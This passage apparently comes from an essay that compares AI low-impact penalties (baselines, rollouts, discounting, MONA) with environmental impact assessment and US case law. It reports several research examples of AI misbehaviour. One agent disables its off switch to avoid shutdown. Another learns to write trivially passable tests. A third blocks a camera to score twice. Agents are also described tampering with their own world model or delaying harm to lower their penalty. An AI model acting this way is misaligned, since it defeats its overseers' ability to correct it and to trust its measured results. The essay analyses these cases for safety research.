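| Sushi, unreachability | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Sushi, relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Sushi, attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Vase, unreachability (discounted) | Saves the vase | Puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Vase, relative reachability (discounted) | Saves the vase | Puts it back | Saves the vase |
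| Vase, relative reachability (undiscounted, losses only) | Saves the vase | Saves the vase | Saves the vase |
| Vase, attainable utility (losses only) | Saves the vase | Mixed | Saves the vase |
| Vase, attainable utility (losses and gains) | Saves the vase | Puts it back | Saves the vase |

Two of the successes are less impressive than they look. With the unreachability measure and the starting state baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone only because the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does, as with the box. The starting state baseline does well in the Vase world because the agent's task there is to stop something from happening.

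The undiscounted version of relative reachability avoids offsetting because it ignores how long a change takes to reverse. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can still put it back, so it has lost no options, receives no penalty, and has nothing to offset. But the measure therefore ignores every reversible change, even one that would take a very long time to undo.

These results show the direction of each incentive but reveal little about its size. The agent gives up nothing by taking the sushi or putting the vase back, so even a tiny penalty can change its behavior. That is probably why tuning the penalty strength did not help. The 2020 paper used a harder version of the Sushi world in which the agent had to take a longer path to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues found that, without a baseline, the exact future-task agent took the detour to get the sushi in every episode, and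 the version with a learned approximation interfered 0.64 times per episode on average. With an initial inaction baseline, the exact agent never interfered, and the approximate version did so 0.05 times per episode. The incentive was therefore strong enough to make the agent take at least a short detour, although the researchers had deliberately chosen the highest penalty strength that still let the agent do its job.

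In the 2018 results, the stepwise baseline produced neither interference nor offsetting under any measure, and Krakovna and colleagues recommended it, combined with relative reachability or attainable utility. Two years later, four of the five researchers and a new coauthor recommended the initial inaction baseline instead.

### The open door

They changed their recommendation because of a small example, the trip to the store that Krakovna later described on AXRP. The agent must open the door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

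Inaction rollouts do detect the danger, as they did with the vase on the belt, and the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door. The table below shows what happens next. It counts only the vase and uses a measure that penalizes losses but not gains.

| The agent's move | Resulting state | Stepwise baseline, with rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and steps out | Outside, door open, vase intact | Vase would have stayed safe: penalty | Vase is intact in both: no penalty |
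| Then either: leaves the door and goes to the store | At the store, vase broken | Vase would have broken anyway: no penalty | Vase would be intact: penalty |
| Or: closes the door | Outside, door closed, vase intact | No loss: no penalty | Vase is intact in both: no penalty |
| And goes to the store | At the store, vase intact | No loss: no penalty | Vase is intact in both: no penalty |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for breaking the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door adds work without reducing the penalty.

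Under the stepwise baseline, no penalty strength β makes the agent go out and close the door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the store is worth 10, closing the door subtracts 1 for lost time, and a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1. The agent then scores 10 − β if it leaves the door open and 9 − β if it closes it, so leaving it open is better at every β. If β is above 10, the agent stays at home. Under the initial inaction baseline, it scores 10 − β with the door open and 9 with the door closed, so it closes the door whenever β is above 1.

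A measure that also penalizes gains makes the stepwise agent worse. After the door is open, the comparison state contains a broken vase, so saving the vase is a departure from it. The agent would pay a second time for closing the door. (This follows from the formula. The 2020 paper does not work it out.)

The Coosa license seems to have the same problem, in that whoever makes the next decision has no reason to repair a harm that the starting point already includes, though this is again an inference from one field to the other. The Ninth Circuit's version of "no action" is almost a definition of the stepwise baseline, with a license period in place of a time step, because it takes all earlier actions as given and examines only the latest choice. The AI method has one advantage, which is that an agent with rollouts has at least been penalized for the vase once, when it opened the door, whereas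 the builders dammed the Coosa in the 1920s, more than forty years before federal environmental assessment began.

The initial inaction baseline can shift too. In the experiments, "the start" is the beginning of an episode. If a company restarts its agent every morning and each day counts as a new episode, yesterday's damage becomes part of today's starting state, and the agent has no reason to repair it, just as the stepwise agent has no reason to shut the door. To prevent this, designers would have to keep one starting date through every restart. But the longer an agent has been running, the harder it is to say what the world would be like without it. After a year without the agent, for example, the office might have hired somebody to do the same work. Analysts have the same difficulty when they try to work out what the Coosa would be like after a century without its dams.

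### Undoing harm without undoing the job

The agent that closes the door behind it is offsetting its own action, just as the agent that puts the vase back on the belt is. Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that this creates a trade-off. The stepwise baseline rules out all offsetting, good and bad, which removes the agent's reason to prevent delayed harm. The initial inaction baseline allows all of it, so the agent may undo the work people wanted.

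In a higher-stakes example from the post, an agent accelerates a car toward its destination, and the car then keeps rolling at a constant speed unless the agent acts. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome under the stepwise baseline, so the agent gains nothing by braking. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

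Whether offsetting an effect is good or bad depends on whether the effect belongs to the task. People wanted the vase off the belt, but the open door was only a means of getting to the store. Krakovna and colleagues propose using the task reward to make this distinction. Instead of a single reward for lifting the vase, the agent would get 1 for every step in which the vase is intact. If the penalty for departing from the baseline is 0.4 per step, the agent gains 0.6 per step by keeping the vase safe and 0 by breaking it. With a single reward of 50, it would lose 0.4 per step by keeping the vase safe after collecting the reward, so it would do better to break it. The method requires the reward per step to be larger than the penalty, since at a penalty of 1.5 the agent would go back to breaking the vase.

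They defend the proposal by arguing that designers have to say what an agent should do but can't be expected to list everything it should not do. Vika also suggested a fallback for tasks where the reward arrives only at completion, which is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt and earned its 50 points, the comparison starts from a world where the vase is safe, so putting it back would count as a loss. This hybrid still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, or delayed harm from the agent's earlier actions would go unpenalized.

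Environmental regulators use their own judgment to separate the two kinds of offsetting. The Coosa license required Alabama Power to aerate the water to keep dissolved oxygen at or above 4.0 milligrams per liter, according to slides on the case from NAEP (2019), an association of environmental professionals. Aeration is the useful kind of offsetting because it reverses an unwanted effect of the dams and keeps the electricity. Federal law encouraged this kind of offsetting. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Commission had to give "equal consideration" to energy conservation, to protecting fish and wildlife and mitigating damage to them, to recreation, and to other aspects of environmental quality.

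A license specifies particular harms to repair and leaves everything else alone. An initial inaction baseline with a good task reward specifies the results to keep and puts pressure on the agent to reverse the rest. The great advantage of the second approach is that it covers harms nobody thought of, but it can also lead the agent to reverse unforeseen benefits. Suppose an agent earns its reward for keeping a repaired water main intact, and the repair also dries out the neighbors' basements. The basements are wet in the baseline, so if the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent has a reason to let the water back in.

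For an agent with a clear task and a definite start, the initial inaction baseline with a reward for keeping the task done seems better than the stepwise baseline. It typically fails when designers describe the job badly, which they can test for before deployment by watching whether the agent undoes its own work. The stepwise baseline fails by allowing harm that happens later, when the agent may already be gone.

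### When doing nothing is a crash

Using either inaction baseline means assuming that doing nothing is a harmless default. Krakovna and colleagues objected to this in 2018 with the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes at the next bend if the driver does nothing. An agent driving under the stepwise baseline could spill coffee over the seats without being penalized, because the coffee also spills in the crash used for comparison.

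They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but admitted that it is hard to define one without referring to the particular task. Environmental agencies do something similar when they define "no action" as continued operation under the existing license. This is sensible for a dam, which might be dangerous if its operators abandoned it, but it also put the damage from the 1920s into the baseline. An agent whose default is to carry on as before would probably have the same problem, because it would not be penalized for any harm its usual routine does.

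The initial inaction baseline avoids the crash if the agent starts from a safe state, such as a parked car. It doesn't help when an agent takes over partway through a task. If a coding agent inherits a half-finished database migration, doing nothing may leave the company's records unusable, and almost any carelessness looks acceptable by comparison.

A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether the baseline should account for this and distinguish defaults that ought to happen from those that ought not to. Krakovna replied that a baseline only describes what happens by default, so that the agent is not penalized for things it did not cause. If somebody dies while the agent is switched off, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

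A more recent experiment by Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, shows what follows from that view. They built small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal past large water vats, some with a person trapped inside. Smashing a vat frees anyone inside but does permanent damage. In the simplest world with a trapped person, an agent that cared only about reaching the goal smashed the vat because it was in the way, and so rescued the person in 98.7 percent of episodes. When the researchers added an impact penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3 percent. The person is still trapped in the comparison state, so the agent was penalized for breaking the vat but not for leaving them there. The rate rose to 99.8 percent only after the researchers added a separate reward for improving the other person's situation.

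Tong and colleagues used the stepwise inaction baseline five years after the door example. They chose it for the familiar reasons that the starting state baseline penalizes changes the agent did not cause and the initial inaction baseline can penalize the agent repeatedly for a single action. They do not discuss delayed harm, and their tests could not have revealed the problem, because in their worlds a vat breaks the moment the agent smashes it, the trapped person never moves, and nothing happens later as a result of a door the agent left open.

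## Setting how far ahead and how widely to look

Whichever baseline designers choose, they also have to decide when to stop comparing outcomes with it. Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent is penalized for a broken vase when it breaks, but only if that happens before the episode ends. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized in advance for any harm that occurs in a simulation, and designers have to end the simulation somewhere or give distant steps less and less weight. Environmental assessors likewise have to choose a final year and a geographic boundary for their study.

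### Where assessors draw the limits

Suppose a company wants to run a mine for 15 years. Acid will start to drain from the waste rock in year 25 and harm a trout stream until year 80. An analyst who sets the period of analysis by the life of the project stops at year 15 and reports no acid. An analyst who uses a planning period, such as the 30 years of the region's land-use plan, reports five years of acid. An analyst who sets the period by how long the trout would take to recover has to look past year 80.

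Project life is easy to defend because the company knows its own schedule, and a planning period lets the analyst use existing forecasts of population and land use. Only recovery time depends on the harm itself, but to use it the analyst needs a rough idea of the harm before deciding how long to study it.

An effect can last much longer than a planning period. When regulators granted Alabama Power a 30-year license for the Coosa River dams, the dams had already been changing the river for about 90 years.

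The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023) tells companies to justify their time limits and to consider how far the effects of other activities will overlap with those of the project. The framework replaced a 2015 policy statement, but for methods it still refers analysts to the technical guidance written for an earlier law, the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012.

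The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's current *Generic requirements for Tailored Information and Studies Guidelines* (2026), an interim version from July, requires a company to set a time limit for each valued component and give its reasons, taking into account the project's schedule, how long the effects last, and the history of the place. The limits for cumulative effects will generally be longer and may run past the end of the project. The August 2025 version, the agency's *Generic requirements for Impact Statements*, recommended one limit covering every phase of the project, plus longer ones covering the timescale on which cumulative effects may occur. The 2026 text leaves more to the company's own reasoning, so it permits a long horizon without clearly requiring one.

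Practitioners seem to find the rules hard to apply. Slides by Nine Degrees Consulting (2025) on improving Canadian cumulative effects assessment list clearer time and space boundaries among the suggested changes to the guidance. This is evidence of confusion, but it doesn't show how often assessors stop too early.

Even a long time limit may cover less than it seems to. Under the 2023 framework, an assessment must include other future projects that are certain and should generally include reasonably foreseeable ones, such as those for which a company has announced that it will seek approval. Few companies announce projects forty years ahead, so a study that covers the mine's own effects for fifty years may include only ten years of other projects' effects. This is an inference from the framework's definitions, not a finding about actual studies.

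The 2026 requirements set spatial limits using three nested areas. The project area is the ground the project occupies. The local study area extends as far as the project's own effects may reach. The regional study area follows ecological, social or economic boundaries, includes places where cumulative effects may occur, and may cross the national border. The company draws these limits separately for each valued component and has to consider how animals move, so a caribou herd may need a far larger area than the insects in a stream.

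Assessing a larger area captures more effects but can make each one look smaller. Losing 50 hectares of marsh removes half the marsh in a valley with 100 hectares, but only 0.5 percent in a region with 10,000. Attainable utility has the same weakness because it divides the total change by the total value of all the auxiliary goals. In the room with two vases, breaking one gave a deviation of 8/20 = 0.4. If the designers add ten goals in other rooms, each worth 8, the deviation falls to 8/100 = 0.08. Relative reachability resists this dilution. Adding an unrelated room multiplies the number of states, but breaking the vase still makes half of them unreachable.

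Researchers did not have to set a study area in the grid-world experiments, because the state included every square. An agent in the real world can count only what its model of the world contains. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalize the agent if they depart from the baseline. The agent would estimate most of these features, and Naiff and Goel warn that this gives it a reason to alter its model until the model shows a low impact. If the agent can do that, widening the study area does little to limit its actual impact.

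### Simulating what happens next

Inaction rollouts begin once the agent has acted, as in the example of the vase on the conveyor belt. A simulator runs the new state and the stepwise baseline forward, with the agent doing nothing more in either. The deviation measure then compares the two sequences of future states, for example by comparing which states the agent could still reach from each. The agent receives a penalty for the difference at the time of the action.

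Designers disagree about which future steps to compare. Turner and colleagues compare the two sequences at a single future step. Krakovna and colleagues objected that this misses anything that happens later, and they use a discounted sum over all future steps instead:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state k steps into the rollout from s, and Vₓ(sₖ) is the agent's ability, in that state, to reach a target state x or pursue a goal x. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so RVₓ is a weighted average over the whole future. The deviation is then

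d = Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s))

where s′ is the baseline, wₓ is the weight given to x, and f either keeps only the losses or counts gains as well.

Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, and V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. In the baseline rollout the vase stays whole, so the discounted average of V is 1. In the actual rollout V is 1 for two steps and 0 from then on, so the average is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². The difference is γ², or 0.81 if γ is 0.9.

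A single comparison nine steps ahead would give 1 for this vase, but it would give 0 if the belt took ten steps to reach the end. It would also miss damage that ends before the ninth step, such as a power cut from the second step to the eighth. The single comparison is simple to compute, but in a world without chance events the discounted sum is not much harder, since the average for a state is (1 − γ) times its current value plus γ times the average for the next state.

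### The off switch

Turner and colleagues use an off switch to show what goes wrong without a rollout. The only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns a reward of 1 per step. Somebody will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. We can set γ at 0.99.

If the agent disables the switch immediately, the agent stays on forever and the goal is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the agent does nothing in the first step, Turner and colleagues put the goal's value at γ/(1 − γ) = 99. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1.

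The difference is so small because the auxiliary values assume the best possible conduct from the next step onward. For an agent whose goal is to stay on, the best conduct is to disable the switch at the second step instead. The formula is comparing disabling the switch now with disabling it a moment later. (The figure of 99 gives the agent nothing for the step in which it waits. If that step also earned 1, the two values would be equal and the penalty would be 0.)

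With a rollout, the agent does nothing in the second step either, and somebody switches it off. The value in that branch is 0, and the penalty is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The discounted sum gives almost the same penalty, 99, because the shutdown appears only one step into the rollout.

The experiments matched the arithmetic. An agent without rollouts left the switch alone only when the penalty strength was above 1, and at that strength no agent without rollouts reached the goal in any task. With rollouts to the ninth step, the agent left the switch alone at the ordinary penalty strength of 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues did not test their discounted sum on this problem. Their code assumed that the same action always has the same result, which was not true in the off-switch world.

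### What discounting does to late harm

The γ² in the vase example generalizes. A permanent loss that begins n steps ahead keeps a weight of γⁿ.

| Steps before a permanent loss begins | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Almost nothing | 0.7% | 61% |
| 5,000 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | 0.7% |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss that lasts only for the current step counts for more than the same per-step loss beginning 500 steps from now and lasting forever. The immediate loss has 1 percent of the total discounted weight over all steps, and the later one has about 0.66 percent.

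A discount factor γ means little unless the length of a step is also stated. For an agent that acts once a second, 500 steps last a little over eight minutes, and harm a year away would keep half its weight only if γ were about 0.99999998. If each step were a year, a γ of 0.99 would leave 74 percent of the weight on harm 30 years ahead, which is fairly far-sighted for a planning period.

The discounted sum also uses the same γ for the rollouts as for the task reward, though the mathematics doesn't require this. Designers who choose a low γ so that an agent finishes its job quickly may also shorten the horizon for harm without meaning to.

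An alternative adapted from environmental assessment would be to set a horizon for each valued component according to its recovery time and give every step within it equal weight. With a horizon of H steps, a permanent loss that begins at step n would have a weight of (H − n)/H. A trampled lawn might get a horizon of 20 steps and an aquifer 1,000, so a permanent loss in the aquifer at step 500 would keep half its weight instead of 0.7 percent. This approach has not been tested in the experiments described here. It would need long simulations, which become less reliable as they get longer. Things that cannot recover, such as an extinct species, have no recovery time to use as H, so somebody would have to choose a cap.

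Each of these rules gives the agent a reason to postpone harm. Under discounting at γ = 0.99, the agent can halve its penalty by delaying the damage by 69 steps. Under the recovery rule, each step of delay reduces the penalty by 1/H. The single comparison is the easiest to exploit, because the agent can avoid the whole penalty by putting the vase on a longer belt, so that the damage happens at the tenth step instead of the ninth. A company whose assessment covered only thirty years could similarly build a waste pond to last forty, but an official who read the plans might ask what happens after that.

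The published experiments used delays far too short to test any of this. In the off-switch world, the shutdown came within two steps, and episodes lasted at most 20. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference once the rollout was long enough to include the relevant events. Krakovna and colleagues' vase experiment also ran for 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, harm 20 steps away still keeps 82 percent of its weight. The results are good evidence that some rollout is better than none when harm is a few steps away, but they can't be extended to harm hundreds of steps away.

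### What the agent does next

A rollout also needs an assumption about what the agent will do after the action under review. Both groups assumed that it would do nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this assumption misjudges any action that needs a follow-up. If the agent jumps, for example, the rollout assumes that it will not prepare for its landing.

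Suppose an agent takes a company's database offline for ten minutes to upgrade it. In the inaction rollout, the agent does nothing after taking the database offline, so the database never comes back and the agent is penalized for a permanent outage. A penalty strong enough to prevent real outages will probably prevent upgrades too.

Lindner and colleagues suggest developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's own current policy. The rollout would then include the restart, and the upgrade would cost very little. But this allows the agent to earn credit for repairs that it may never make. Once the database is offline, the stepwise baseline takes the outage as given, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to finish the job, just as it gave no reason to close the front door. A perfectly accurate forecast of the agent's conduct would show the database staying offline, and the agent would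 pay for the outage after all. A forecast based on how the agent behaved last month, or on what it says it will do, might not. (Lindner and colleagues do not discuss this problem, which follows from combining their suggestion with the stepwise baseline.)

Environmental assessors routinely count promised repairs. Canadian assessments judge residual effects, those that remain after mitigation, so the forecast assumes that the company will do what it has promised. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada requires each essential measure to be a specific, measurable and verifiable commitment, and it asks for evidence that the measure works. The forecast must reflect any doubt about the measure's effectiveness. Under the 2023 framework, a valued component also belongs in the cumulative assessment if its protection depends heavily on uncertain mitigation.

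A designer could apply a similar rule and give credit for a repair only when something other than the agent's later choice secures it. Inaction rollouts already do this in part. If the agent sets a timer to restart the database before taking it offline, the rollout shows the database coming back without further action from the agent. The agent therefore has a reason to arrange the repair in advance, as a careful engineer would. This won't help with a jump, because the agent can't arrange the landing in advance. For acts like that, designers probably have to trust some forecast of the agent's behavior, and a record of finished jobs is better evidence than a stated intention.

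Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole plan for the next τ steps, rather than one action at a time, and the designers compare the result with doing nothing for those τ steps. The plan can include both the outage and the restart, or both opening the front door and closing it. This amounts to using the initial inaction baseline within the τ-step window.

The compromise has limited forms of both baselines' faults. The agent may undo work that people wanted during the window, and harm that occurs after the window goes unpenalized. Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting is desirable, and that even undesirable offsetting may do little damage over a short period. Reversing an old change is more dangerous because other people may have come to rely on it. If an agent moved a footpath last week, it can probably move it back, but after ten years there may be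 houses along the new route.

The window works best if the agent has to carry out the plan it chose. If it can replan at every step, it can include closing the door in each plan and never do it. The window's length also needs to match the task. Ten minutes might be enough for a database upgrade, but planting trees would need a window of years, which would leave the agent free to offset effects that people had come to depend on. A fixed window therefore seems reasonable for short jobs with an obvious end, combined with a rollout from the end of the window to catch harm that hasn't happened yet.

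### When every act changes the distant future

One objection to comparing futures at all is that, over a long enough horizon, no action has a low impact. Naiff and Goel give the example of somebody lifting a finger. The movement slightly disturbs the air, which eventually changes the weather. A couple then conceives a child a few seconds later than they would have, and a different person is born.

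Lindner and colleagues explain that in a chaotic environment, the state after almost any action eventually looks very different from the baseline. Almost any action therefore incurs a large penalty, and the agent does best by doing nothing. If the designers lower β until the agent acts, the penalty can no longer distinguish serious damage from ordinary variation. The problem is worse for a more capable agent because it can predict more of the differences.

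Ignoring fine detail does not fully solve this. Lindner and colleagues note that chaos also affects coarse features, such as whether it rains on a particular day. Looking only at large objects can make the problem worse. Naiff and Goel repeat an example by Armstrong in which an AI's actions push the Earth very slightly in one direction, and after a billion years the planets' orbits have shifted noticeably. A measure based on displaced mass would rate this shift as a far larger effect than killing everyone on Earth.

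A better reply is to measure options instead of exact states. Two futures may have different weather every day, but if an agent has smashed the only kiln in town, making pottery is harder in both. This reply works for attainable utility with broad goals, but it does not work well for relative reachability over exact states, because in a chaotic world each act puts a huge number of exact states permanently out of reach, and nearly all of them differ in ways nobody cares about. The argument for including goals like "the cat is alive, wherever the pot happens to be" therefore gets stronger as the horizon gets longer.

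Another reply, which Lindner and colleagues also take from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities. Suppose rain falls on 30 percent of days whether or not the agent acts, but chaos makes the weather in the two futures independent. If designers compare one simulated future with the other, the weather on a given day will differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If they compare the chance of rain, they will find no difference, but they could still detect an action that raised the chance to 35 percent. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this method.

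Analysts writing environmental impact statements likewise consider several possible conditions instead of trying to forecast the weather on a particular day decades ahead. Under the 2026 Canadian requirements, companies plan for floods of different likelihoods, such as a 5-year and a 100-year flood, and for a range of climate scenarios.

Naiff and Goel conclude that an agent should be held responsible for the impact it can predict. People assign responsibility in much the same way, but if designers apply this rule literally, an agent could lower its penalty by causing harm through a process too complex to forecast. Comparing probabilities would partly close this loophole, because starting something dangerous and unpredictable still raises the chance of harm, even when nobody can predict where the harm will occur.

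### Leaving the foresight to someone else

There is also a case against training agents to optimize over the long run at all. An agent that learns to reduce a penalty over hundreds of steps may learn long plans that its designers do not understand, and some of those plans could work by tampering with how the penalty is measured. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," proposes training agents to be short-sighted and leaving judgments about the future to an overseer.

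An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also counts discounted future rewards when it chooses an action. A MONA agent maximizes only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This is the same as setting γ to 0. The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing how the action turned out, or else the agent could earn approval by manipulating the outcome.

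MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get a high score in an undesired way. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, within their formal model, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgment.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, set in a small grid world, the undesired strategy was to block a camera and then score twice. An agent under an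 environmental penalty might similarly block the sensor that counts the trout.

This approach also affects the choice of baseline. Under the initial inaction baseline, the penalty for an open door applies only when the vase breaks, and a MONA agent would ignore it because that happens in a later step. A stepwise penalty with rollouts applies at the moment of the action, so even a completely short-sighted agent would respond to it. The stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door afterward, but the overseer can provide one by approving of closing doors. A designer who trains a short-sighted agent therefore has good reason to prefer the stepwise baseline, despite its faults with a far-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss impact penalties, so this combination is an inference, but it seems compatible with their rule against using real outcomes because a rollout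 is only a simulation.

An environmental assessment is already a kind of non-myopic approval, since officials use a study to judge a project's future effects before it begins. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to use methods as elaborate as prediction markets or entire research projects, so an impact statement could easily be one of them. Both kinds of approval can also miss important effects. If the overseer overlooks groundwater, as most of the impact statements in Ball's sample did, a short-sighted agent may drain the aquifer by accident. But it has no reason to drain the aquifer as part of a long plan, which is an advantage over an ordinary agent that has found a gap in its penalty.

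The agent also gives up good strategies that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. They proposed the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

Their evidence is limited in the same way as the rest, because the experiments with language models had only two steps per episode and only the grid world ran longer. When an agent's mistakes could take years to appear, an agent that plans only a short way ahead under a careful overseer looks safer than one that plans far ahead with a penalty on long-run effects, mainly because the overseer can take time and consult other people. A rollout of a few hundred steps may be enough for a household robot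 that leaves doors open, provided the simulator models the wind.

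## Following effects that pass through other people's decisions

A simulator that models the wind leaves out the burglar who might come through the open door. Burglars are harder to predict than wind, and they also raise a question about responsibility. Many people would call the theft the burglar's doing because the burglar chose to steal. Others would say the agent should have expected the theft because an open front door invites it. Environmental assessors disagree in the same way about the shops that developers build beside a new bypass.

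Designers of a penalty have to decide whether it applies to a harm when the agent's act only made someone else's harmful act more likely, but they don't have to settle who is to blame.

### Foreseeability and authority

For decades, US agencies worked under the foreseeability test, which made a highway agency study the shops even though other people would build them.

Under the rival test, an agency studies an effect only if it has authority over the activity that produces it. A highway agency does not approve shops, so it can leave them out.

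The two tests treat probability differently. Suppose developers are 95 percent certain to build the shops, and there is a 5 percent chance that the road's embankment will collapse into the trout stream. Under the foreseeability test, an analyst has more reason to study the shops than the collapse. Under the authority test, the analyst studies the collapse and can ignore the shops, even if developers were certain to build them.

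### The Uinta Basin railway

The US Supreme Court moved American law most of the way from a test of foreseeability to a test of authority in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case began in 2020, when a coalition of Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railroad regulator, for permission to build about 88 miles of track connecting the oil-rich Uinta Basin, in Utah and Colorado, to the national rail network. Trucks were hauling the basin's crude over high mountain passes. Trains could instead carry it to refineries, most of them on the Gulf Coast.

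The Board published an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. It covered the effects of the line itself on wetlands, land use and big game. It also mentioned that the activity the railway made possible could produce up to about 0.8 percent of national greenhouse gas emissions, but it did not fully analyze the extra drilling at one end or the extra refining at the other. The Board approved the railway in December 2021. Several environmental groups and Eagle County, Colorado, which more oil trains would cross, challenged the approval in court.

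The challengers won in the D.C. Circuit in 2023. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that court's reasoning. The Board could refuse the railway if its environmental harm outweighed its benefits, and more oil production was the "undisputed purpose of the railway." The Board could therefore prevent the effects of the drilling by refusing the line, so it had to study them.

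The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025, with Justice Gorsuch taking no part. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of five and spent much of the opinion telling judges to defer to agencies about what an impact statement should contain. The majority also gave two reasons for leaving the drilling and refining out of the analysis.

One was proximate cause, a concept from accident law. If a student could not have picked a lock without taking a locksmith's class, the locksmith is a factual cause of the student's burglary. Courts would not usually call the locksmith a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility. In the majority's view, an oil well is a separate project and "breaks the chain of proximate causation" between the railway and the well's pollution. The majority accepted that such pollution might be "factually foreseeable" but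 held that this was not enough.

The other reason was that the Board does not regulate wells or refineries. The majority held that when an agency cannot prevent an effect because it has limited authority over the relevant actions, it is not a legally relevant cause of that effect.

The two courts meant different things by the power to prevent an effect. The D.C. Circuit meant the Board's power to refuse the railway, while the Supreme Court asked whether the Board had any power over the wells.

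An effect can be distant or delayed and still belong in the analysis. The majority's examples of effects that may count include runoff into a river that harms fish many miles away and emissions that drift downwind. The drilling falls outside the analysis because somebody else has to decide to drill. The majority also allows for a gray area, such as housing that a developer builds next to a ski resort at the same time as the resort, and tells judges to defer to the agency in close cases.

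Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. She would require an agency to study an effect only if the study could produce information the agency could act on. Railroads are common carriers, which must carry the goods of anyone who pays, and the Board's governing law creates a presumption in favor of new lines. She concluded that the Board could not lawfully reject a line because of the oil it would carry, so studying the oil could not have changed the decision. Under her reasoning, an agency with broader power to refuse projects would still have to study the wells.

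### The case for a line, and what gets past it

The majority wanted agencies to be able to draw a "manageable line" because causal chains have no natural end. The railway leads to more oil, which leads to more gasoline, then more driving and perhaps new suburbs. Forecasts get worse at every step. The majority complained that decades of litigation had turned a short statute from a "legislative acorn" into a "judicial oak," and that fewer projects were getting built as a result. It also expected other federal, state, local and tribal authorities to examine the drilling and refining when those activities came before them.

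Kranz and Perls object that the Court offered no evidence for that expectation. Most federal environmental laws regulate one source and one pollutant at a time, so every agency can do its job without anyone studying the overall effect. They also doubt that shorter studies will reduce delays much, since research on permitting has found that long delays are rare and often come from understaffed agencies and inconsistent standards.

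Another objection is that the ruling fits poorly with the rules on who can sue. To bring a case in a US federal court, a person must show an injury "fairly traceable" to the decision they are challenging. If the Board had refused the railway, the owners of the basin's oil rights could have met that test, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law*. The link from the railway to the wells would then be strong enough to let an oil owner sue but too weak to make the Board study the wells' pollution. The two tests serve different purposes, so this doesn't prove the majority wrong, but it suggests that proximate cause is more a policy choice about where to stop tracing effects than a fact about railways and wells.

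Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that the ruling allows segmentation by jurisdiction. Older law barred agencies from dividing one project into pieces to make each piece look harmless, but now a project can be divided according to the limits of each agency's authority.

Paterson's main example is Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline that would have carried up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Canada. The State Department had authority only over the border crossing, but its 2014 impact statement still estimated that extracting, refining and burning the oil would emit at least 147 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Burning the fuel accounted for 61 to 79 percent of the life-cycle total. Under the 2025 ruling, the department could have limited its report to emissions from building the pipeline and pumping the oil through it.

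He also sees a break with a 1989 decision, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. On his reading, the Supreme Court held that the Forest Service had to discuss ways to reduce a ski resort's harm even though it could not make the operator adopt them. An agency can usefully tell the public about a harm it has no power to stop, and the public can take the information to someone who can stop it.

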